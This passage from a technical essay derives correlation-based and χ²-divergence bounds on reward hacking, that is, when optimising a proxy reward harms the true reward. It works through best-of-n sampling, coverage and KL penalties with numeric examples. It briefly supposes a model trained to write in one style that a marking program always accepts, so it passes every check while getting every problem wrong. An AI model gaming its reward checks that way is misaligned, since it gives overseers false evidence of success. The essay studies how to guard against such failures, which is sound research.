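$$g\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

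The proof is short. Let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the standardised proxy and true reward, which are the two bracketed factors in the definition of $r$. Under the base policy, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their product has mean $r$.

Averaging a reward under the new policy is the same as weighting it by $w$ and averaging under the base policy. Since $\tilde z$ and $z$ average zero under the base policy, replacing $w$ with $w-1$ makes no difference, so

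$$\tilde g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}[(w-1)\,\tilde z],\qquad g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}[(w-1)\,z].$$

Subtract $r$ times the second equation from the first:

$$\tilde g-r\,g=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[(w-1)(\tilde z-r z)\big].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of $w-1$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The mean square of $\tilde z-rz$ is $1-2r\cdot r+r^2=1-r^2$. Therefore

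$$\tilde g-r\,g\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

and solving for $g$ gives the theorem.

$\tilde z-rz$ is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. In the worst case, the policy changes only to raise this part. A higher correlation makes this part smaller, and a small χ² limits how much a policy can gain from it.

If $r$ is 1, the penalty vanishes and the true gain is at least the proxy gain for any finite χ². The two-room proxy could correlate perfectly with the true reward and still be hackable because shuttling has an infinite χ², which the theorem does not cover.

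Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same inequality for a language model answering a single prompt, with mean squared error in place of correlation. The average error of the reward model on the new policy's answers is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\cdot\text{mean squared error under the base policy}}.$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a similar lemma to show how well a reward model's accuracy transfers to a new policy. In the three-action example, the proxy is wrong by 22 on the rare action C, and its mean squared error is 0.0484. A policy that always takes C has $1+\chi^2$ equal to 10,000, so the bound is $\sqrt{484} = 22$, which equals the proxy's error on C.

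The mean squared error version makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale, whereas correlation doesn't depend on scale. The error version also allows for some error when the policy hasn't changed, since χ² is then zero but $1+\chi^2$ is one. The correlation version compares the new policy with the base policy, so an error that affects both equally cancels.

Huang and colleagues also show that no method can avoid a loss of roughly this size. For any algorithm that uses only the base policy and the reward model, there is a true reward, consistent with the given error, under which the algorithm does worse than some other policy by at least a quarter of $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\cdot\text{error}}$, where χ² is that of the other policy.

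### Turning the bound into a training objective

Designers cannot compute the true gain, but they can compute everything on the right-hand side of the theorem once they have a value for $r$. Multiplying by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and dropping the base policy's proxy return, which is a constant, turns the bound into something to maximise:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)\;-\;\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

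This is the ordinary proxy objective with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The coefficient $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ comes from the theorem. It includes the standard deviation of the proxy, which designers can measure, but not that of the true reward, which they may not know. The coefficient is 0.44 times the proxy's standard deviation at $r=0.9$ and 0.14 times at $r=0.99$.

The base policy has a bound of exactly zero. The policy with the highest bound therefore has a bound of at least zero, and its true return is at least the base policy's. Training doesn't have to find that policy to be useful, because any policy with a positive bound improves on the base policy, however the designers found it.

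For a fixed χ² and a fixed, non-negative proxy gain, the bound rises with $r$. Underestimating the correlation therefore gives a bound that is too cautious but still valid, while overestimating it may leave the designer with no guarantee.

### The exact worst case

The theorem's bound is valid but usually lower than it needs to be. Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, along with a fixed mean and standard deviation. They look for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of these rewards, which they call a max-min problem. For any given policy they find the worst reward in closed form. The normalised gain under it is

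$$r\,\tilde g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde g^2}.$$

They derive this by Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. A shorter route is to split the true reward into a part along the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it:

$$z=r\,\tilde z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and zero correlation with $\tilde z$. The first part contributes exactly $r\tilde g$ to the true gain. The only uncertainty is in what the change of policy does to $e$.

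The change of policy splits in the same way:

$$w-1=\tilde g\,\tilde z+v.$$

The coefficient of $\tilde z$ is $\tilde g$ because $\tilde g$ is the average of $(w-1)\tilde z$. The remainder $v$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance $\chi^2-\tilde g^2$. Since a variance can't be negative, $\chi^2$ is at least the squared proxy gain, $\tilde g^2$.

Because $e$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde z$, only $v$ can affect it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of $v\,e$ is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde g^2}$, which gives the formula. The worst case occurs when $e$ points opposite to $v$. A true reward with this $e$ always exists mathematically, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

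When $v$ is zero, the gain in true reward is certain. A policy that changes the occupancy of each pair in proportion to its standardised proxy reward gains exactly $r\tilde g$ of true reward, but Theorem 5.1 guarantees only $\tilde g(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. At $r=0.9$ the actual gain is $0.90\tilde g$ and the guaranteed gain is $0.63\tilde g$. At $r=0.5$ they are $0.50\tilde g$ and $0.27\tilde g$.

Despite these gaps, the two bounds turn positive at the same point. The exact worst case is above zero when $r\tilde g$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde g^2}$. Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in $\tilde g^2$ turns this into

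$$\tilde g>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

which is also the condition for the bound in Theorem 5.1 to be positive. A designer who only wants to know whether an improvement is certain can use either.

Geometry explains the coincidence. Treat $\tilde z$, $z$ and $w-1$ as arrows, with the correlation between two of them as the cosine of the angle between them. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so that $\cos\alpha=r$, and $\beta$ the angle between the proxy and the change of policy, so that $\cos\beta=\tilde g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the rule that links three such angles, the law of cosines on a sphere. It implies that the angle between the true reward and the change of policy is at most $\alpha+\beta$. The exact worst case is therefore $\sqrt{\chi^2}\cos(\alpha+\beta)$, which is positive as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below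 90°. It exceeds the bound in Theorem 5.1 by

$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\tan\alpha\,\big(1-\sin(\alpha+\beta)\big),$$

and this difference disappears when $\alpha+\beta$ is exactly 90°.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also limits the sum of two such angles to 90°, but it does not weight state-action pairs by how often the base policy visits them.

### Checking the bounds on three actions

The table applies both bounds to the three-action example, where the two rewards disagree only about action C, which the base policy takes once in 10,000 steps. All gains are normalised.

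| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Best of 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Best of 100 | 1.01 | 1.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1.09 | 91.2 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 9,999 | −20.04 | −19.61 | −19.61 |

In four of the five rows, the actual gain equals the worst case. With only three actions, fixing the mean, the variance and the correlation leaves two possible true rewards, which are mirror images of each other. C is disastrous under one, as in the example, and more than 23 standard deviations better than average under the other. Policies that take C too often do worst under the first, which is the true reward in the example. Always taking A does worst under the second because it never takes C, but the loss is slight because the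 base policy takes C so rarely.

The worst case occurs for every best-of-$n$ policy here, so the guarantee ends at 489 draws, exactly where the true return drops below the base policy's.

Maximising either bound keeps the policy from always taking C. Maximising the objective from Theorem 5.1 gives a policy that takes A 99.93% of the time and C the remaining 0.07%, nearly seven times as often as the base policy does. Its true return is 0.986, where the best possible is 1. Maximising the max-min objective gives a policy that takes C 0.03% of the time and has a true return of 0.994.

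The two objectives behave similarly because both depend on the policy only through its proxy gain and its χ², and both increase with the gain and decrease with χ². Both are therefore maximised by policies with the highest proxy gain for their χ², and they differ only in how large a χ² the best policy has. With the proxy standardised and the objective divided by $r$, Liu and colleagues' penalty is $\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde g^2}$ with a coefficient of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$. It applies only to the part of the policy change that isn't proportional to the proxy, but its coefficient is higher than that of the objective from Theorem 5.1. At $r=0.5$, for example, the coefficients are 1.73 and 0.87 respectively.

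### When no policy earns a guarantee

If there is only one state, a designer can always get a positive bound from a correlated proxy by shifting probability slightly towards each action in proportion to its standardised proxy reward. With more than one state, a positive bound may be impossible when much of the proxy's variation comes from things the policy can't control.

Suppose a robot runs a café kiosk. The proxy reward is takings, and the true reward is the owner's long-run profit. Half the days are sunny, which adds 3 to both rewards, and half are rainy, which subtracts 3 from both. Each day the robot decides whether to pester customers to buy more. Pestering adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward, and leaving customers alone does the opposite. The base policy pesters customers on half of the sunny days and half of the rainy days.

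Both rewards have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10 and their covariance is 9 − 1 = 8, so the correlation is 0.8. This correlation comes entirely from the weather, and anything the robot does to raise the proxy lowers the true reward. Pestering every day has a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, well below the 0.6 that a positive guarantee requires. No other policy has a higher ratio of proxy gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the robot rightly gets no positive guarantee. Only a correlation above 0.95 would rule out a true reward of this kind.

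If we exchange the two effects, pestering adds 3 to both rewards and leaving customers alone subtracts 3, while sunshine adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward, and rain does the reverse. The correlation is still 0.8, but pestering every day now has a proxy gain of 0.95. The bound in Theorem 5.1 is 0.44, the exact worst case is 0.57 and the actual true gain is 0.95. Maximising the bound leads to pestering every day, which is also the best policy under the true reward.

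Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, it may be impossible to raise the bound above zero (Lemma A.3), but maximising the bound may also lead to the optimal policy for the true reward (Lemma A.4). A designer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone how much there is to gain from optimising. The gain also depends on whether the policy can influence what makes the proxy vary. In the first kiosk, a designer could find the problem by subtracting from each reward its average for that kind of day before correlating the two, which would give a correlation of −1.

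### Best-of-n sampling with a normally distributed proxy

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a convenient test of the guarantee because its χ² has a simple formula. Suppose that a language model's outputs all have different proxy scores, none of them common enough to turn up twice. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score lower than a given output, so that $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The best of $n$ draws falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density ratio of $n\,u^{n-1}$, and

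$$\chi^2=\int_0^1\big(n\,u^{n-1}-1\big)^2\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this formula and shows that it is an upper bound more generally. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, had found that a similar formula for the KL divergence, long treated as exact, can greatly overstate the distance when the same outputs recur. The χ² formula can also overstate it. In the three-action example with 1,000 draws, the formula gives 499, but the true χ² is 91. A designer who used the formula would conclude that the guarantee stops holding at 45 draws instead of 489.

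If proxy scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution, the normalised proxy gain is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This average has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. The table below combines those values with a correlation of 0.9.

| Draws | Proxy gain | χ² | Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case | True gain if jointly normal |
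|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.26 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 29.3 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 99.3 | −1.77 | −1.70 | 2.47 |

The guaranteed gain is highest at eight or nine draws, depending on the bound. It is still positive at 57 draws and negative at 58. With a correlation of 0.5 it would stay positive only up to five draws, and with 0.99 up to a little over 1,000. It always becomes negative eventually, because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows roughly as the square root of $n/2$, while the highest of $n$ normal draws grows much more slowly. Huang and colleagues prove a matching result for mean squared error, showing that for some pairs of rewards the loss from best-of-$n$ grows with the square root of $n$.

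The true reward can still rise after the guarantee lapses. The last column assumes that the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, so the true reward is 0.9 times the standardised proxy plus independent normal noise. Changing the policy does not affect this noise, so the true gain is 0.9 times the proxy gain at every $n$. At 200 draws the true return is 2.47 standard deviations above the base policy's, although the worst case is 1.70 below it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same result for a proxy equal to a normal true reward plus independent normal noise. The true reward always rises in that case, but by less than the proxy suggests, because optimisation partly selects for the noise.

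The worst case requires a much stranger true reward. At 60 draws, the worst possible reward is 1.2 standard deviations above average for outputs whose proxy score is one standard deviation above average, and 0.9 above for those whose score is two above. It then drops sharply, to below average for the top 1.2% of proxy scores and to 1.5 standard deviations below average for a score of three. For a different $n$, the drop would come at a different point, so no single true reward produces all the figures in the worst-case column.

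The risk of such a plunge depends on how the proxy errs at the top of its range. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used another reward model to stand in for the true reward, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Independent normal noise can't produce that pattern, which the paper attributes mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

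Independent noise can also defeat the purpose of the guarantee without making the true reward plunge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers a proxy equal to the true reward plus an independent error with a much heavier tail, so that extreme errors are far more common than extreme true rewards. As the required proxy score increases, the average true reward of the outputs that reach it returns to the base policy's average. The correlation under the base policy can still be 0.9 if the error has finite variance. With that same correlation, strong selection can therefore raise the true reward indefinitely, leave it where it started or push it far below the base policy's, depending on outputs too rare to affect the correlation much.

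## What does the correlation leave open where the base policy rarely goes?

State-action pairs that the base policy never visits have no weight in the correlation $r$. Changing the true reward on one of them from 9 to minus a million leaves $r$ unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case true reward on such pairs can be arbitrarily bad, so anyone who plans for the worst case has to avoid them.

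The lower bound of Laidlaw and colleagues covers only policies with a finite χ² divergence from the base policy, which visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. Similar requirements appear throughout the theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data and can't try actions itself. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state that methods that reweight recorded rewards require the policy that produced the data to give some probability to every action the new policy might take.

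A base policy that gives every action some probability in every state meets the requirement for all new policies. Language models do this automatically because their last layer gives every possible next token a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. But the probability can be tiny. Suppose a robot must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row to reach the last room of a building, and one wrong choice ends the run. A base policy that tosses a coin each time gets there about once in a million runs. If every sequence of choices instead leads to a different room, there are about a million last rooms, and any base policy will rarely reach some of them. Jiang and Xie use a branching environment of this kind to show that sometimes no data can cover all policies well.

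### How wrong the proxy can be on a rare pair

For pairs that the base policy visits only rarely, the correlation does set a limit, though a loose one. Let $\tilde z$ and $z$ again be the standardised proxy and true reward. Under the base policy, the mean square of $\tilde z-rz$ is $1-r^2$. This mean square is a sum over all pairs, in which each pair contributes its base occupancy times its squared gap. No contribution is negative, so none can exceed the total. On a pair with base occupancy $p$, therefore,

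$$|\tilde z-rz|\le\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{p}}.$$

The table gives this limit in standard deviations.

| Base occupancy of the pair | $r=0.9$ | $r=0.99$ | $r=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 436 | 141 | 45 |

Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 tightens the limit on the gap between the proxy and true rewards about as much as making the pair ten times more common under the base policy. If the pair's probability is one in a million, even a correlation of 0.99 allows a gap of 141 standard deviations.

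Designers know the proxy and want to know the true reward, so the reverse form is more useful. The mean square of $z-r\tilde z$ is also $1-r^2$, so $z$ lies within the same distance of $r\tilde z$. For action C in the three-action example, $z$ could therefore be anywhere from −19.6 to 23.5, and its actual value is at the bottom of that range.

Theorem 5.1 gives nearly the same figure, a lower bound of about −20 standard deviations on the true gain from always taking C. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9998 for that bound to be positive. If C had a base probability of one in a million and the same standardised proxy reward, the correlation would have to exceed 0.999998.

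The proxy can't be this wrong on many rare pairs at once, because all pairs share the total of $1-r^2$. If the gap is the same on every pair in a group with combined occupancy $P$, it is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/P}$. With language models, the group usually matters more than the single output, because almost every long answer is unique but many answers can share a flaw.

Suppose a program marks answers to maths problems as right or wrong. Half of the base model's answers are right, and the program's marks have a correlation of 0.99 with the truth. For yes-or-no scores split this evenly, the correlation is about 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement, so the program is wrong on about one answer in 200. If those errors are scattered, they do little harm. But they may all fall on answers in one style, which are always wrong and which the program always accepts. A model trained to write only in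 that style would then pass every check while getting every problem wrong.

### Low error on the data, high regret afterwards

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for learned rewards. An error-regret mismatch, as the paper defines it, occurs when a reward model has a low expected error on its data distribution but optimising it produces a policy with high regret.

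They do prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. The bound for uniform closeness shows why, and how low the error must be. Suppose every pair has a weight of at least $p$ in the data. An average absolute error of $\varepsilon$ then allows an error of at most $\varepsilon/p$ on any one pair, so full optimisation loses at most $2\varepsilon/p$. In the three-action example, the average error is 0.0001 × 22 = 0.0022. It would have to be about 21 times smaller to guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the range of true returns.

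Their negative result is that, for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch. For example, suppose a bad policy visits only pairs whose total weight in the data is below $\varepsilon$, and a reward model gives the pairs the bad policy visits the highest possible reward but is exactly right on all others. The model's average error is below $\varepsilon$ times the range of the true reward, yet the bad policy is optimal for it.

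Better data can't always prevent a mismatch. If a question has 1,000 terrible answers, any data distribution over the answers gives at least one of them a probability of 0.001 or less. An average error of 0.1% of the range therefore can't rule out a mismatch on that question.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy, as it usually does for language models. With the common KL penalty, the policy that maximises the penalised proxy reward takes each action with probability proportional to its base probability times exp(proxy reward / penalty coefficient). Suppose the base policy takes C once in a million steps, and C has a proxy reward of 19 and a true reward of −20. The correlation is 0.999. With a coefficient of 1, which is about one standard deviation of the proxy, the maximising policy takes C 99% of the time.

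A stronger penalty would have kept this policy away from C, but a designer who knows only that the average error is small can't tell how strong the penalty has to be.

### Coverage

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning study the same problem under the name *coverage*, or how well the recorded data represent the pairs that a new policy would visit. One measure, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest density ratio on any pair. Jiang and Xie describe a tighter one, the average of the squared density ratio under the data, which never exceeds the largest ratio. This average equals $1+\chi^2$, so the penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound depends on a quantity that offline learning researchers already used for much the same purpose. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* makes the connection for language models and attributes overoptimisation to partial coverage.

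In the theory, methods differ in which policies the data must cover. For example, a gambler might choose between two slot machines using a record of past plays. One machine paid 5 on average over 1,000 plays, and the other paid 8 on average over two plays. Picking the higher average means picking the second machine, whose average may be high only because somebody was lucky twice. This way of choosing is reliable only if the record covers every machine well, a condition known as all-policy coverage.

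A cautious gambler would instead calculate a lower confidence limit for each machine and pick the machine with the highest limit. Jiang and Xie show that the loss from this choice is at most the amount by which the best machine's limit underestimates its average payout, however poorly the record covers the other machines. They call this principle pessimism. It requires the record to cover the best machine well, a condition they call single-policy coverage.

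Maximising the lower bound from the correlation is pessimistic in just this sense. The proof of Theorem 5.1 also works with the signs reversed and gives an upper limit on the true gain,

$$g\le\frac1r\Big(\tilde g+\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Let $\pi'$ be any policy the designers would have liked to find. The policy with the highest lower bound has a true gain at least as high as the lower bound for $\pi'$. It therefore falls short of $\pi'$ by at most the distance between the upper and lower limits for $\pi'$, which is

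$$\frac2r\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi')}.$$

At $r=0.99$, this is 0.28 standard deviations if $\pi'$ has a χ² of 1, and 28 if it has a χ² of 10,000. Designers can therefore do nearly as well as any good policy that the base policy covers well, but they have no useful guarantee of matching good policies that it covers poorly. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for mean squared error, using a method whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

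In ordinary offline learning, the gambler's uncertainty comes from having few plays, so it shrinks as the record grows. The gap between a proxy and the true reward, however, is a fixed flaw in the proxy. Running the base policy for longer can show how large $1-r^2$ is, but the designers have to improve the proxy to reduce it.

Knowing something about the form of the error can also yield a stronger guarantee from the same correlation. Jiang and Xie describe coverage measures for functions that are weighted sums of a few features. Such a measure can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite, because the data only need to cover the relevant combinations of features, not every pair.

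For example, suppose that $\tilde z-rz$ is a weighted sum of several features that are uncorrelated under the base policy, each standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. On a pair where one feature is two standard deviations above average and the others are average, the gap is at most $2\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r=0.99$ that is 0.28, even if the base policy has never visited the pair. The assumption is hard to justify, however. A few features may well describe how average speed tracks commute times in ordinary traffic, but that relationship does not hold when the on-ramp is blocked.

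### Why sampling does not settle the matter

In practice, designers have to estimate the correlation, which they can do by having experts supply the true reward for a sample of the pairs the base policy visits. In the three-action example, the probability that 1,000 draws contain no C is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The two rewards agree perfectly on A and B, so the estimated correlation is then exactly 1. In the other 10% of samples, C appears at least once, which is at least ten times its expected frequency, and the estimate drops to about 0.81 or lower. A sample of this size practically never gives an estimate close to the true correlation of 0.976.

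Wu and colleagues give a simple rule for bounding the probability of an outcome that hasn't been observed. If its probability is $p$, then $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a $p$ of about $3/k$. So if C doesn't appear in 1,000 draws, the designers can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.003. If its probability were 0.0001, they would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Draws from the same run of a policy tend to resemble each other, and when they do, 1,000 of them give less information than 1,000 independent draws.

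Knowing that C has a probability of at most 0.003 isn't enough for the designers to put a lower limit on the correlation. They also need to know how bad C could be, because the correlation could be negative if C's true reward is extreme enough.

A labelled sample supports a stronger guarantee when the true reward can't take extreme values. Suppose the program that marks maths answers agrees with the experts on all of 1,000 labelled answers. Then, with 95% confidence, it disagrees with the truth on at most 0.3% of the base model's answers, and $r$ is at least 0.994. A policy whose answers always pass has a normalised proxy gain of 1, so its guarantee stays positive as long as χ² is below about 83. In general, $n$ labelled answers with no disagreements support a χ² of up to roughly $n/12$. A policy with a larger χ² could be producing mostly answers from the 0.3% that the sample missed.

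### Confidence intervals and uncertain correlations

Liu and colleagues propose estimating $r$ from labelled samples and using Fisher's interval to express the uncertainty. The method converts the estimate $\hat r$ to a scale on which its error has roughly the same size for every correlation, and adds and subtracts a margin there,

$$\frac12\ln\frac{1+\hat r}{1-\hat r}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

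before converting the two ends back. With $\hat r=0.99$ and $n=1{,}000$, the 95% interval runs from 0.989 to 0.991, which looks very precise.

The interval assumes that the two rewards are jointly normal, so that the behaviour of extreme draws can be inferred from ordinary ones. The three-action example violates this assumption badly. When the sample contains no C, the converted estimate is infinite, and the interval shrinks to the single value 1. When it contains one C, the interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.83. With 1,000 draws, the 95% interval therefore practically never contains the actual correlation. With 10,000 draws, it does so about 37% of the time, when the sample includes exactly one C.

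So the interval is reasonable for a proxy with many small, independent errors, but misleading for one with a rare, large error. Rare, large errors are the kind that lead to reward hacking, and designers can't tell from a sample that contains none whether their proxy has one. They would do better to use some of the labels on pairs that the base policy seldom visits but the optimiser is likely to favour, such as those with the highest proxy rewards. Such a sample needs reweighting before it can be used to estimate $r$, but it is far more likely to include C.

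Liu and colleagues' other proposal is to accept that $r$ is uncertain and choose the policy whose largest regret over a range of values of $r$ is smallest. A policy's regret at a given $r$ is the difference between the highest guaranteed gain of any candidate at that $r$ and the policy's own guaranteed gain.

The gains below illustrate this rule for best-of-$n$ sampling with a normally distributed proxy, when $r$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99. They are exact worst cases, in standard deviations.

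| Draws | Guaranteed gain at $r=0.5$ | Guaranteed gain at $r=0.99$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| 50 | −2.67 | 1.61 | 2.85 |

Seven draws minimise the largest possible regret, but if $r$ is 0.5, the result could be worse than the base policy. Planning for the lowest correlation in the range leads to two draws, which keeps the guarantee but gives up much possible improvement. Minimax regret is a sensible compromise for designers who mind missed gains as much as losses, but it is the wrong rule for those who mainly want to avoid doing worse than the base policy. Both approaches require the range to include the actual correlation, and a range based on Fisher's interval may not.

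### The price of staying close

A policy that keeps to well-visited pairs avoids unknown harms but also misses unknown benefits. In the two-room example, the base policy never crosses back from B. If crossing back really is worth 18, the value the proxy gives it, shuttling has a true return of 6, against 4 for settling in B. The correlation is 1 whether the true reward for crossing back is 9 or 18, so the guarantee excludes shuttling in both cases.

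How much this matters depends on how good the base policy already is. The normalised true gain, like the proxy gain, is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A model that answers half of its problems correctly can in principle reach all of them with a χ² of 1. The robot that reaches the last room once in a million runs needs a χ² of about a million to get there every time. A guarantee is still possible at a large χ² if the proxy identifies success reliably enough, but the designers couldn't confirm that it does. In 1,000 runs the robot would almost certainly never succeed, so the true reward would be the same every time and the sample correlation would be undefined.

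Experiments on language models give some idea of how far training moves beyond what the base model already does. Wu and colleagues compared several models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, allowing most of them a thousand or more attempts at each problem. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 2,388 problems, the base version alone solved another 175, and the trained version alone solved another 48. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more solutions than they gained, although both numbers were small. The trained models were generally better on a single attempt, so training had mostly made them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

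Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that training can't make practically unreachable answers reachable, but it is less convincing than the experiments. In the proof, an answer's probability can grow by a factor that is exponential in the answer's length times the number of training steps. They treat this factor as negligible because it is finite, but it could be enormous for long answers and long training. By contrast, *ProRL* reports that prolonged training on varied tasks uncovered strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling. The 48 newly solved problems came from a model trained with that method, so the disagreement is mainly about how common such discoveries are. Neither result settles what longer training of much larger models can reach.

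During training, *ProRL* resets the reference policy from which the penalty measures distance. Designers who rely on a correlation could similarly improve the policy within the guarantee, make the result the new base policy, measure the correlation again with fresh labels, and repeat. Each round allows only a limited departure from the current base policy, but over many rounds the policy can reach pairs that the first base policy hardly ever visited.

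The correlation must be measured again when the base policy changes, as the three-action example shows. Best-of-100 sampling takes A about 99% of the time and C about 1%, and its true return is 0.79, far above the original base policy's. If the resulting policy becomes the new base policy, the correlation under it is −1, because C has a higher proxy reward than A but a lower true reward. A sample of 300 labelled draws would contain at least one C about 95% of the time, and one is enough to reveal the reversal. Designers who kept using the old correlation of 0.976 would conclude that they could safely keep increasing the share of C.

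## Which measure of distance from the base policy must be limited?

Under the lower bound from the correlation, the quantity to limit is the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. Most language model training instead penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This penalty compares actions rather than occupancies, and it is much smaller than the χ² divergence when density ratios are large.

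### Actions or occupancies

In Theorem A.5 of *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues use a four-state environment to prove that no penalty on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Such a penalty can fail because one early choice can determine everything that happens later.

The three-action example becomes a four-state environment if the choice is permanent. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with doors to rooms A, B and C, and each door locks behind it. From its first step on, the robot earns the rewards that the action with its room's letter earned before. The base policy keeps its old probabilities, so it picks C once in 10,000 runs. The density ratios don't change, so the correlation is still 0.976, and the policy that always chooses C still has a χ² of 9,999 and a true return of −20.

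A penalty on actions barely reflects this. In the hall, the KL divergence between always choosing C and the base policy is ln 10,000, or 9.2. There are no choices inside the rooms, so the divergence there is zero. Averaged over time with the same weights as the return, the divergence is $(1-\gamma)\times 9.2$, which is 0.09 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.009 for $\gamma=0.999$. Always choosing C has a proxy return 1 higher than always choosing A, so for any penalty weight, it also has the higher penalised return when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Penalising the χ² divergence between action distributions replaces 9.2 with 9,999, but always choosing C still has the higher penalised return when $\gamma$ is even closer to 1.

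*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) limits how much a change in a policy's action probabilities can shift the states it visits. It measures both changes by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The shift in visited states is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average change in action probabilities, or 99 times for $\gamma=0.99$. The robot in the hall reaches this limit. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that policy improvement guarantees based on such limits become vacuous as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

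Designers can avoid part of the problem by summing the action divergences over a run instead of averaging them. The KL divergence between occupancies is never larger than the discounted sum of the KL divergences between actions, and in the hall both are 9.2.

For χ², limiting the total divergence between actions does not limit the divergence between occupancies. Suppose a cellar lies behind two doors in a row, and the base policy opens each door it reaches once in 10,000 times, so it ends up in the cellar once in 100 million runs. A new policy opens the first door 1% of the time and then always opens the second. The χ² divergence between actions is 0.98 at the first door and 9,999 at the second. The new policy reaches the second door in only 1% of runs, so the total, weighted by how often it reaches each door, is about 101. But if the robot spends nearly all its time wherever it ends up,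 the χ² divergence between occupancies is about 10,000. With other probabilities, the total for actions can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between occupancies is arbitrarily large.

### Why language models are a special case

When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds a token. Every text can arise in only one way, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum over tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues use this in Lemma A.6 to show that

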